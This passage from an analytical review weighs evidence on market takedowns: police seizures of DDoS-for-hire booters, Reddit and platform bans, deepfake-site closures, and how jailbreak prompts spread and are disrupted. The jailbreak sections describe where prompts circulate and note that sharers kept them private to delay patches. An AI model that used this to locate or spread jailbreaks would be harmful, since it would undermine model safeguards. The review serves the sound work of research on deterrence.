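(UDP is the internet protocol that reflection attacks exploit. The booters' own totals are more than a hundred times what anyone else recorded, so only their ups and downs are worth using.)

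The last column makes it harder to credit the police with the whole drop. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The researchers still think the seizures had an effect, because all four datasets show a significant drop in 2022 and only two do in 2021, but they treat their estimate as an upper limit. The estimate is also very uncertain. For Hopscotch, the 95 percent interval runs from a 3 percent drop to a 62 percent drop, and two years of data include only two Christmases, too few to establish what is normal for the season.

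Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks, and on Hopscotch they rose above it. None of the four datasets shows a significant change after the May seizures.

### How attacks recovered while the seized sites stayed quiet

The visit counts cover only the seized domains, their replacements and a few police-run decoys. They miss customers who moved to other booters, but the honeypots still recorded those customers' attacks.

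Customers had plenty of other booters to move to. Two large ones, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves of seizures. They grew no faster than before, so the researchers attribute the recovery to small new booters, none of which took much of the market. Booters are easy to set up because the code for many of them has leaked over the years. After the December seizures, at least one operator who was quitting offered his code for sale, which could have put another seller in business.

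Visit counts and attack counts also weight users differently. Somebody who looks at a booter once out of curiosity adds one visit and no attacks, whereas a heavy customer can order hundreds of attacks. One subscriber's software kept sending attack orders to a seized booter for about six weeks, apparently without anyone noticing that the site was gone. When the May seizures hit the replacement sites, visits fell by 70 percent and then recovered in two weeks. The researchers took this as a sign that a smaller, more committed group of users remained. That would match the drug markets, where most people who stopped trading after a closure had traded little.

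Visits to the seized brands give the misleading impression that the December seizures were a lasting success. Researchers studying jailbreak sellers could easily be misled in the same way, because traffic to a named website is simple to look up and there is no equivalent of honeypot records for misuse of AI.

### Closing the places where customers find a booter

*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, studied earlier actions using honeypot data from 2016 to 2019 and, for the later part of that period, the booters' own attack totals. It matched five drops in attacks to events.

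| Event | Attacks compared with the expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of a large booter, vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
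| FBI seizes 15 domains, three operators arrested, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell clearly below the trend, then linked each to an event, so they would have attributed a dip with another cause to the nearest event. The deepest dip in the table is linked to a court sentence, yet Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. The durations are also uncertain. The same researchers later put the recovery after the 2018 seizures at about six weeks, not ten.

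The longest dip in attacks followed Hack Forums' decision in October 2016 to close its section for booters and ban their advertisements, which took no booter offline. The forum acted after a telephone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Sellers had advertised in the section, and customers had compared services there and assured each other that using them was normal. After the closure, sellers scattered to their own channels on Discord and Telegram. A replacement forum opened a few months later and had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. Several later forums under the same name failed.

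This is the closest case in the booter record to closing a jailbreak forum, and it suggests that making a service hard to find can matter more than removing some of the sellers. But Hack Forums may not deserve all the credit. Israeli police had arrested the suspected operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier, and in December 2016, in the middle of the 13 weeks, police in more than a dozen countries arrested 34 people and questioned or cautioned 101 suspects in an operation against booter customers. Sellers also adapted. By 2022 customers were finding booters through Telegram, and a seized booter could announce its new address on its own channel within a day. A jailbreak seller who loses a website can do the same.

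Payment was another weak point. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and operators turned to cryptocurrency. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, which found that only 11 percent of the customers who had paid by PayPal went on to pay in bitcoin. The rest may have stopped buying attacks or switched to a booter that still took PayPal, but we can't tell from this figure how many did each. vDOS stayed open despite losing most of those customers, and was probably profitable until the arrests.

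### Warnings and fake booters

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) used Google advertisements to warn people in the UK who searched for a booter that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues judged the campaign by comparing attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones, since the two countries share a language and much of their booter culture. Attacks on both rose through 2017, with slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8 while the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for at least six months and began to climb again in August.

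The researchers think the warning advertisements worked because most of the growth in attacks came from new customers, many of whom believed that booters were legal, and the advertisements reached these people before they bought anything. Existing customers do not search for a booter, so they never saw the advertisements. This fits the British data, in which attacks stopped growing but didn't fall.

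Still, this evidence comes from one campaign in one country, compared with only one other country. A British court sentenced a young man over vDOS at about the time the advertisements began. In April 2018, police took down Webstresser and then planned to visit or warn 250 of its British users. Either event could have added to the effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results. A similar warning about jailbreaks would also be weaker where using one is not a crime.

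In 2022 the NCA went further and ran fake booters. It set them up before the December seizures because it expected customers of the closed sites to look for replacements. People who registered got a warning instead of an attack, and police visited a few of them in person. The NCA mainly wanted customers to doubt every booter they found, whereas Dutch police had run the Hansa drug market to collect evidence on its users.

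The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months. They had 1,234 visits on their busiest day, December 30, roughly a third as many as all the domains seized that month and their replacements. Interest had mostly faded within about a week. After the NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023, some people on Hack Forums warned others to avoid attack-for-hire sites altogether. The researchers also found that users there feared arrest more than they had five years earlier, when users mocked the abilities of British police.

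*Taking Down Booters*, the team's own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that this kind of doubt is a powerful deterrent in a market that depends on seeming low-risk. The attack counts give this claim little support, because they had already recovered by the time the NCA made its announcement, and the regression does not test for a second dip afterward. There are few posts about fear, and some of the discussion began with messages the NCA itself had posted on the forum. People can also become more nervous without changing what they do.

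### Police action since 2024

Police now combine seizures with warnings and repeat both more often. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters. In May 2025 Polish police arrested four administrators while US authorities seized nine domains. Several of those arrested had run sites that US authorities had seized before, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

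A larger operation followed in April 2026. CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown* reports that authorities from 21 countries made four arrests and obtained data on more than three million user accounts. They sent warnings to over 75,000 people, had more than 100 addresses removed from search results and bought search advertisements aimed at young people. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* describes the department's part in the operation and acknowledges that booters have kept proliferating in recent years.

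These announcements give counts of domains, arrests and letters, but not of later attacks. They do show that some sellers keep coming back. In September 2026 the Justice Department seized the site of a booter with more than 550,000 users. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, notes that the department had already seized another of the booter's domains in 2022.

The mass warnings are probably the most interesting part of the 2026 operation, because they go to existing customers, whom the British advertisements of 2017 could not reach, and because a letter from the police is hard to dismiss as a rumour. If attacks stay below trend for much longer than six weeks, police would have a reason to put more effort into warning customers and less into seizing domains.

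### Sabotaging deliveries in an experiment

Police rarely try one measure at a time, so the booter data cannot show the effect of distrust alone. Gallo and colleagues could isolate it in their artificial markets. In each round, a seller produced up to two goods of high or ordinary quality. Buyers saw the price, the claimed quality and the seller's past ratings, and rated the seller after each purchase. The researchers ran 14 markets in each of four versions. One version was undisturbed, one had failed deliveries, one had a fifth of its ratings replaced with random scores, and one combined both kinds of interference.

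Only part of the 70 percent loss of efficiency came from the missing goods. Efficiency was still 55 percent lower after adjusting for them, because buyers became reluctant. In the last ten rounds, buyers declined 40 percent of the time when something was on offer, compared with 25 percent in undisturbed markets. The damage also grew over time, as sellers' average earnings fell from 33 points a round in the first half to 18 in the second. Sellers in undisturbed markets earned about 49 throughout.

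Sabotage also helped the biggest seller, who made 59 percent of sales, compared with 41 percent in undisturbed markets. Small sellers lost their reputations faster because sellers who failed all their customers had more trouble selling in the next round, while those who failed only one of two did not. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20 percent chance of failing every customer, but a seller with two sales had only a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2).

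Gallo and colleagues point out that a dominant seller could become a more powerful criminal but would also be easier for police to watch. Collier and colleagues saw the same opportunity after the 2018 seizures left one booter with about 60 percent of the market. But the two largest booters survived both waves of seizures four years later, so a concentrated market is not always easy to disrupt.

Corrupting the ratings had no statistically significant effect on efficiency, sales or earnings. Buyers tended to return to the seller they had used in the previous round, and buyers who already know a seller have less need of a rating. Sellers earned 22 percent less with corrupted ratings, but chance could explain that gap, and with only 14 markets per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The false scores were also random, so some of them raised the ratings of bad sellers.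 Police trying to damage a market this way would presumably aim false complaints at the best sellers, which the experiment didn't test.

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Their average age was 39, three quarters had a degree, and they earned about $13 for just under an hour. Nearly 800 people took part, but the researchers kept only the 392 whose whole group finished. The participants may be tolerable substitutes for booter customers, who don't seem to be experienced criminals either. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. The participants are worse substitutes for sellers, who may depend on the income, can offer refunds and have to consider the risk of prison.

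The experiment's rules limit how well its results apply to real markets more than its participants do. Nobody could enter the market, leave it for a rival or start again under a new name. In the real booter market, new sellers brought the attacks back, so the 70 percent figure is probably far above what the same sabotage would achieve outside the laboratory. The sabotage also continued to the last round, so the experiment shows that distrust builds up under constant sabotage, but not how long it lasts afterward.

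The provider of a hosted model could cause similar failures for people who resell access to it by repeatedly closing accounts or patching jailbreaks. Buyers in the experiment did not know about the interference, so they had reason to blame the seller. A jailbreak seller could blame the AI company, and customers might well believe this because they know that AI companies try to stop jailbreaks. The interference would still interrupt the service, but it might harm the seller's reputation less than it did in the experiment.

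## Where do people go when a platform bans their community?

Some people sell jailbreaks, but many others swap prompts for free on general platforms such as Reddit and Discord. A platform's owner can close these communities within hours, without involving police or a court, and Reddit has already banned its main jailbreak community. Most research on such bans concerns hate groups and conspiracy theorists. Researchers measure how much members post and how hostile the posts are, so their results are better evidence of whether a community survives than of whether people can still get what it shared.

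### Reddit's bans of 2015

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers who mocked overweight people, under a new rule against harassment. That August it closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues followed the members of both forums through the rest of 2015.

The researchers studied everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum, 22,211 people in the first and 3,347 in the second. They paired each member with a Reddit user who had never posted there but used other forums that members liked. The pairs were matched on account age, total posts and karma, the score Reddit users earn from others' votes. Comparing the two groups removes the effects of anything that affected all of Reddit, such as a protest that July in which moderators shut more than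 2,000 forums.

After the ban, 21 percent of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of their counterparts. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Members who stayed posted about as much as their counterparts, but their language changed. The researchers tracked the words most distinctive of each forum, keeping only those used mainly as hate speech. Members had used these words far more than their counterparts before the bans, and afterwards the gap shrank by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for r/CoonTown.

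Part of that fall was inevitable, because the earlier figures appear to include what members wrote in the banned forums. The forums they moved to provide better evidence. Members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other Reddit forums, and members of r/CoonTown did so in 275. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users of those forums used significantly more hateful words than before.

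Reddit could achieve this because it controls every forum on its site. Members of r/fatpeoplehate tried to open more than 99 replacements, and Reddit quickly closed them. Police who seize a drug market have no such power over the next one, just as Reddit had none over other websites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation. They concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful.

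### What moved to Voat

That conclusion may be too pessimistic about r/fatpeoplehate. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 posts and comments in the matching Voat community in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. Voat therefore replaced only about 7 percent of the Reddit forum's volume, since Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data contain 1.2 million posts from the forum between January and the ban, or about 680,000 per 90 days. The two counts come from different datasets, and some members may have gone to sites that neither covers, but the community seems to have mostly dissolved.

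*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared the two bans. It found that members of r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in September 2018, were far more likely to move.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the time of the ban | 70,739 | 24,569 |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 4% | 32% |
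| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Toxic share of comments, on Reddit before and on Voat after | 29%, then 36% | 21%, then 30% |

(The migration figures are estimates. The researchers assumed that any surge in new Voat users above the earlier trend came from the banned forum, and that the same username on both sites meant the same person.)

The r/GreatAwakening members who left Reddit for good posted nearly as much on Voat as they had before, often to the same people. Monti and colleagues think this is because QAnon was part of these members' identity, while r/fatpeoplehate was a casual pastime. But Voat also already had several QAnon communities by 2018, whereas in 2015 it was so small that the influx from Reddit crashed its servers. Two bans are too few to separate the effect of commitment from that of having an established place to go. People who swap jailbreaks vary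 in commitment, but they already have other forums and chat channels to move to.

The newcomers also changed Voat. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six of its ordinary communities, on subjects such as gaming and technology, through four waves of Reddit bans and found that toxicity doubled. In most months fewer than 5 percent of newcomers became well connected, so the change came from the number of newcomers rather than from new leaders. The researchers could not tell banned Reddit users from others who joined in the same period, so they could not determine how much of the change the bans caused.

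### Communities that move to their own site

Some banned communities set up their own websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two whose leaders organised the move. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. The researchers fitted one trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, leaving out the 15 days on either side.

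Both communities shrank when they moved. Daily posts fell by 55 percent of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and by 73 percent for r/Incels, and fewer people posted or joined. The remaining users posted more per person, which could mean that the ban had motivated them to post more. To check, the researchers looked at people who kept the same username. The 8,651 they could match from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for all users, so the most active members were the ones who had moved. These people typically posted about 40 percent less on the new site than they had on Reddit.

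Toxicity rose on the Trump site but did not change significantly on the incel site. Among posts that mentioned r/The_Donald's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic was 42 percent higher than before. The share also rose among the matched users, so the departure of milder members cannot fully explain the increase. Even if the 42 percent rise had applied to every post on the Trump site, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about a third, because the total number of posts fell to 45 percent of its earlier level (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64).

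Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that Reddit gave these communities an audience but also restrained them with its rules, and that they lost both when they left. A jailbreak community with its own site would likewise attract fewer curious passers-by, and its members could post prompts that Reddit would have removed. But a community may shrink without the members who move becoming less active. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab, another lightly moderated site.

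### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, already had its own site when internet companies tried to shut it down in 2022. That August a member falsely told police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murder, and police raided her home. She started a Twitter campaign to make companies stop serving the forum. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) traced the effects in *No Easy Way Out*, using a complete copy of the forum's 10 million public posts, messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic.

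Cloudflare, which had shielded the forum from denial-of-service attacks, dropped it on September 3. A Russian competitor took over but withdrew two days later, and a third company served it until September 15. The forum then disappeared for about a week, and for another week in October after a major network operator blocked its traffic. The owner brought it back by hosting it through a company he had founded and sending traffic through other networks. By then the campaign against it had faded, from nearly 900 tweets on its busiest day in August to hardly any by late September.

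Kiwi Farms members gathered on Telegram during the outages and returned when the forum reopened. The forum's largest rival gained no significant activity. The publicity raised searches for Kiwi Farms sevenfold for a few days. The site came back within weeks and was online at the end of 2022, but its posts, active users and traffic were then all about half what they had been. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were any safer.

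The researchers report that 87 percent of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, who had written 80 percent of the posts. This fits the pattern on the drug markets, but the percentages exaggerate the losses. The two groups together include every account that had posted since 2013, so a person who lost interest in 2016 is counted as driven away by the 2022 campaign. About 1,500 newcomers also arrived, and they were unusually hostile for a few weeks before becoming only as hostile as everyone else.

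Halving the number of posts would matter less on a jailbreak forum, because a reader may need only one prompt that works. The archive matters more. A platform ban has an advantage over shutting down an independent forum, because Reddit removes a banned community's old posts, whereas the owner of an independent forum can keep a backup and restore everything.

### Following people instead of posts

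Posts are a poor guide to how many people use a prompt, since most readers presumably never write anything. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) counted readers using records from paid volunteers who let the Nielsen Company track the websites and apps they used. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline on January 11, 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol, and stayed offline until February 25.

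Use of other fringe networks rose so much during the shutdown that total fringe use was higher than before. News of the attack could have attracted people who had never used Parler, so the researchers compared Parler users with similar people who had used other fringe networks but hardly any Parler. Relative to that group, Parler users became 11 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe network on a given day on a computer, and 16 points more likely on a phone. This roughly offset the fall in their Parler use, so their overall use of fringe networks did not change significantly.

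The study covers six weeks of great political upheaval, and only 344 of the people tracked were Parler users. But it comes closest to showing what the same person does after losing a source, which is the question that matters for jailbreaks. It also shows how a ban can work where it is enforced, almost completely if measured by Parler's own figures, and still achieve nothing overall.

### MrDeepfakes

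The closest precedent involving generative AI is MrDeepfakes, a website for deepfake pornography (fake sexual images or videos of real people, usually women who have not consented). In February 2018 Reddit closed r/deepfakes, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. MrDeepfakes opened within a week, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many of the subreddit's members moved there. The site hosted videos and had a forum where people helped each other make them. The ban probably encouraged this specialised site, which lasted seven years.

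On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them when notified. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes closed, saying a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Unlike Kiwi Farms, it did not find a way to operate without the provider it lost.

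Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effects on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They call two of the sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for deepfakes of well-known people. On Website B, users upload and tag pornographic images. On 4chan, the third site, they studied a board where people request sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86 percent asked for AI-made or otherwise faked sexual images of real people, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

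For each deepfake section, the researchers built a synthetic control from other pornographic sections of the same site. They measured the gap between the two over the 23 weeks after April 28, then ran the same test on the other sections for comparison.

| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
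| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The first five rows show increases that stood out from the other sections. For 4chan this is weak evidence, because a section has a one in ten chance of ranking first among ten by luck. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it. They note that deepfake activity outgrew its control in five of seven cases, but those cases come from only five sections, because two sections appear twice. If each section is counted once, deepfake activity outgrew its control in three of five.

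### Was it displacement?

The data show that deepfake activity on these three sites did not collapse after April 2025. This is evidence against a strong deterrent effect up to September, but not against one from later prosecutions. It is much less certain that the extra activity came from MrDeepfakes.

The House vote and the closure came seven days apart. Weekly data can't separate their effects, so the researchers treat them as one event. Around the same time, an incident took 4chan offline from April 14 to 25, and its boards were still returning to normal in mid-May. Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models, also tightened its rules in April and has since removed models of real people, which may have sent some of its users elsewhere to make requests.

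Website A is the most natural destination for MrDeepfakes users, but its posts began to outpace the control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the new law, or reacted to a British deadline on March 16 for sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap in posts stayed about the same, at 763 a week. This shows that the growth was real, but doesn't link it to the closure. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, so it might have attracted people who expected a crackdown, but users could hardly have known in March that a supplier would abandon MrDeepfakes in May.

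On Website B the timing is off in the other direction. Posts tagged "AI-generated" dipped slightly until mid-June and then shot up. People who have lost their usual site tend to find another one sooner than that, as drug buyers and Parler users did. The tag also covers any image made with AI, including images of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags are closer to what MrDeepfakes offered, and neither showed a significant change. (Users may have started avoiding those two tags after the law passed, which would hide some growth.)

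The increase is also too large to be former MrDeepfakes contributors carrying on as before. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in its lifetime, according to an earlier study the researchers cite. That is about 130 posts a week over seven years. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week relative to its control, more than five times as many. It also gained about 2,500 extra new contributors over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes, although that count includes people returning after two months away. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and some of its many viewers may have begun posting elsewhere. Even so, most of the growth probably had another source.

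Better tools are an obvious possible explanation. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. It links their spread to new general-purpose image models that are easy to adapt. Demand was also growing. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that sexual content made up a rising share of the custom requests for which Civitai users offered rewards.

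The synthetic control probably removes only part of this growth. It combines other kinds of pornography, including photographs, videos, cartoons and 3D renders. Better image generators may add to some of these, but probably less than they add to deepfakes. The control can match steady growth in deepfakes before April 28, but if a better tool speeds up that growth afterwards, the method attributes most of the extra growth to the law and the closure. Ranking the sections against each other cannot show whether users moved to a deepfake section or got a better tool, because the section could rank first in either case.

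### What would tell displacement from growth?

The most direct way to test whether people moved is to match usernames across sites. If MrDeepfakes users had moved to Website A, many of its new contributors should have usernames that also appeared on MrDeepfakes. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, already includes such matches between banned Reddit communities and Voat. This method misses people who change their usernames, and it cannot work on 4chan, where users don't have them. Tracking volunteers' browsing, as in the Parler study, would solve both problems and also capture people who only view content, if enough of the volunteers had used the original site.

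Searching for posts that mention a move is an unreliable way to track migration. When Ahmed tried it on Voat and checked the results by hand, only about a fifth of the flagged posts were about migration, and the software missed 87 percent of the posts that were about it. In the Voat community that replaced r/fatpeoplehate, the share of such posts fell after the ban, from 3.8 to 0.6 percent, because the newcomers mostly talked about other things.

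AI-made sexual images of fictional characters would also be a better control group, because they benefit from the same tools but had little to do with MrDeepfakes. If those grew just as fast, better tools would be the likely explanation. Daily counts could show whether activity jumped in the days after May 5 or continued an earlier rise. If users moved from MrDeepfakes, activity should rise most on the sites that shared the most users with it before it closed, whereas a better image generator should raise activity even on sites that shared none.

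## How do jailbreak prompts spread, and does closing their communities slow them?

Most of what researchers know about how jailbreak prompts spread dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The chatbots these jailbreaks targeted are long obsolete, but the data still show who shared jailbreaks and how the prompts moved between platforms.

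### How a prompt travelled in 2023

People copy a prompt, change a few lines and post it again, so the researchers needed a way to recognise altered copies. They counted the single-character edits that would turn each jailbreak into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the linked prompts into 131 groups. (Shen and colleagues call these groups "communities", which is easy to misread. Each is a family of similar texts, not a set of people.)

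For most of 2023, prompt families started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family appeared in one Reddit forum on January 8, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Nine in ten families stayed small. On average, two accounts shared a small family in two places over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each of the 11 largest in seven places over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether a prompt works, since users pass on the ones that do and drop the rest.

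One family of prompts spread much more slowly. The Discord users who had it asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. It took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. The last new prompt in that family dates from about two and a half weeks after it reached Reddit. This fits the idea that publicity led to a patch, though a single case could easily be coincidence.

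Many people supplied jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Another 28 posted over more than 100 days and shared about nine jailbreaks each, or roughly 250 of the 1,405. Banning all 28 would have removed about 18 percent of the supply. A few sellers took most of the money in the drug markets, but jailbreak sharing had no similarly small group that police could arrest to cut off the supply.

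Amateurs can contribute because a jailbreak need not be elaborate. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million real conversations with chatbots, using measures such as variety of vocabulary and how far the text could be compressed. They did not find that jailbreak attempts were significantly more complex than other conversations. (These are measures of the text, and a simple text can still take ingenuity to invent.)

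The route changed in September 2023, when websites began supplying more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data. Two of the largest families appeared only on a single website. Users had begun publishing prompts there already bundled with a chatbot, while Reddit and Discord served more to promote them. By that autumn, closing the Reddit and Discord groups would have been too late to cut off the websites' supply of prompts.

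### Where prompts appear now

For *PromptTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues used software to search for jailbreaks and similar attacks between January and May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts.

| Where the researchers found the prompts | Shen and colleagues, 2022–23 | Gasmi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 33% | 43% |
| Reddit | 30% | 31% |
| Prompt-collection websites | 36% | not searched |
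| GitHub, a site for sharing code | not searched | 18% |
| Security forums | not searched | 8% |

The two columns do not show a trend, because each team found prompts only where it looked. Gasmi and colleagues left out the websites that had dominated in late 2023. They also monitored three general Reddit forums about AI but not r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which was devoted to jailbreaking.

Gasmi and colleagues conclude that people develop jailbreaks on Discord before the prompts move to slower platforms. That may be right, but their data cannot show it, because they collected data at only one point in time and did not follow any prompt from one site to another. Their diagram of how a prompt spreads uses a hypothetical example.

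Most of the prompts performed poorly. The researchers tried each one in 71 altered versions on nine commercial models, and 2 percent of the attempts produced harmful content. Many of the alterations may have spoiled a prompt that worked as posted, so this figure doesn't tell us how many of the 198 were any good. (In a smaller set of tests, the paper gives success rates of 11 percent for prompts it rates low-risk and 17 percent for the rest, and it does not reconcile these with the 2 percent.)

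Research from 2026 covers more places but gives fewer numbers. Open Measures, which tracks activity on fringe platforms, found that people now discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Posts on X advertise the jailbreaks and link to the other platforms, although the report's author describes that part as more of an impression than a measurement. The security company Bitsight monitored the trade from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, lists forums, GitHub, Telegram and direct messages among the places where it found jailbreaks, and reports that some prompts from 2023 are still circulating. Those prompts may have stopped working long ago.

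Neither account lists Reddit as a main location. Reddit's ban of its largest known jailbreak forum might explain that, but Open Measures focuses on fringe platforms and might not have looked closely at Reddit anyway.

### How fast jailbreaks change

Closing a source of new jailbreaks would hurt the people who rely on it if jailbreaks changed completely every few weeks, because they would need a steady supply. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly jailbreaks change. They trained a detector, a program that flags likely jailbreaks, on one month of examples from early 2023 and ran it unchanged on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent, so it still caught most of them.

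The detector was getting worse but still identified about 19 in 20 jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any request, evolve slowly. If so, most new prompts are variations on older ones, and someone who understands last month's prompts can probably understand this month's without a forum.

The data may exaggerate how slow the change was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were simulated uses of only 76 prompts from the website JailbreakChat. The researchers drew ten a day at random, favouring prompts with many votes or quickly rising votes, so each prompt appears about 40 times on average. Shen and colleagues say that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in this part of the data is old prompts gaining and losing popularity, and these should be easier to detect than new ones. The detector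 also tests only whether a text looks like a jailbreak, not whether it works.

### The end of JailbreakChat

JailbreakChat is also the first natural experiment, since it was a well-known collection that ended. Alex Albert created it in early 2023 to gather prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own. Visitors could add jailbreaks, try them out and vote them up or down (Fortune, 2023). The site stopped adding prompts within months, and Piet and colleagues say its maintenance ended in 2024.

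No one has reported a drop in jailbreaks after JailbreakChat went quiet. JailbreakChat accounts for 79 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, while FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing site, accounts for 405. The websites' share of new jailbreaks rose after JailbreakChat went quiet because FlowGPT had more than replaced it. But FlowGPT may have been growing for other reasons, and JailbreakChat faded over many months, so there is no clear date from which to measure an effect. Much of JailbreakChat's content also came from forums that remained open, so losing it would have made jailbreaks less convenient to find but would hardly have reduced the number that existed. Piet and colleagues were also able to rebuild the collection from 188 archived copies.

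### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

On December 18, 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and over 229,000 by the time of the ban, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site. Users said they had received no warning. Visitors found a notice that the community had violated Rule 8.

Reddit's Rule 8 forbids users to "break the site" or interfere with its normal use. Sharing prompts for another company's chatbot does not obviously do either. Some people speculated that the prompts threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece hostile to the ban, criticizes Reddit for citing the rule without a detailed justification.

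Reddit's later statements do not clear this up. Spam accounted for 76.7 percent of the communities that Reddit banned from July to December 2025, and lack of moderation for 98.4 percent of the rest, which leaves about 0.4 percent for every other reason. Either this ban was very unusual or Reddit recorded it as spam or lack of moderation. When Reddit later clarified Rule 8, it mentioned automated accounts, unauthorised copying of data and respect for users' deletions, but not jailbreaks.

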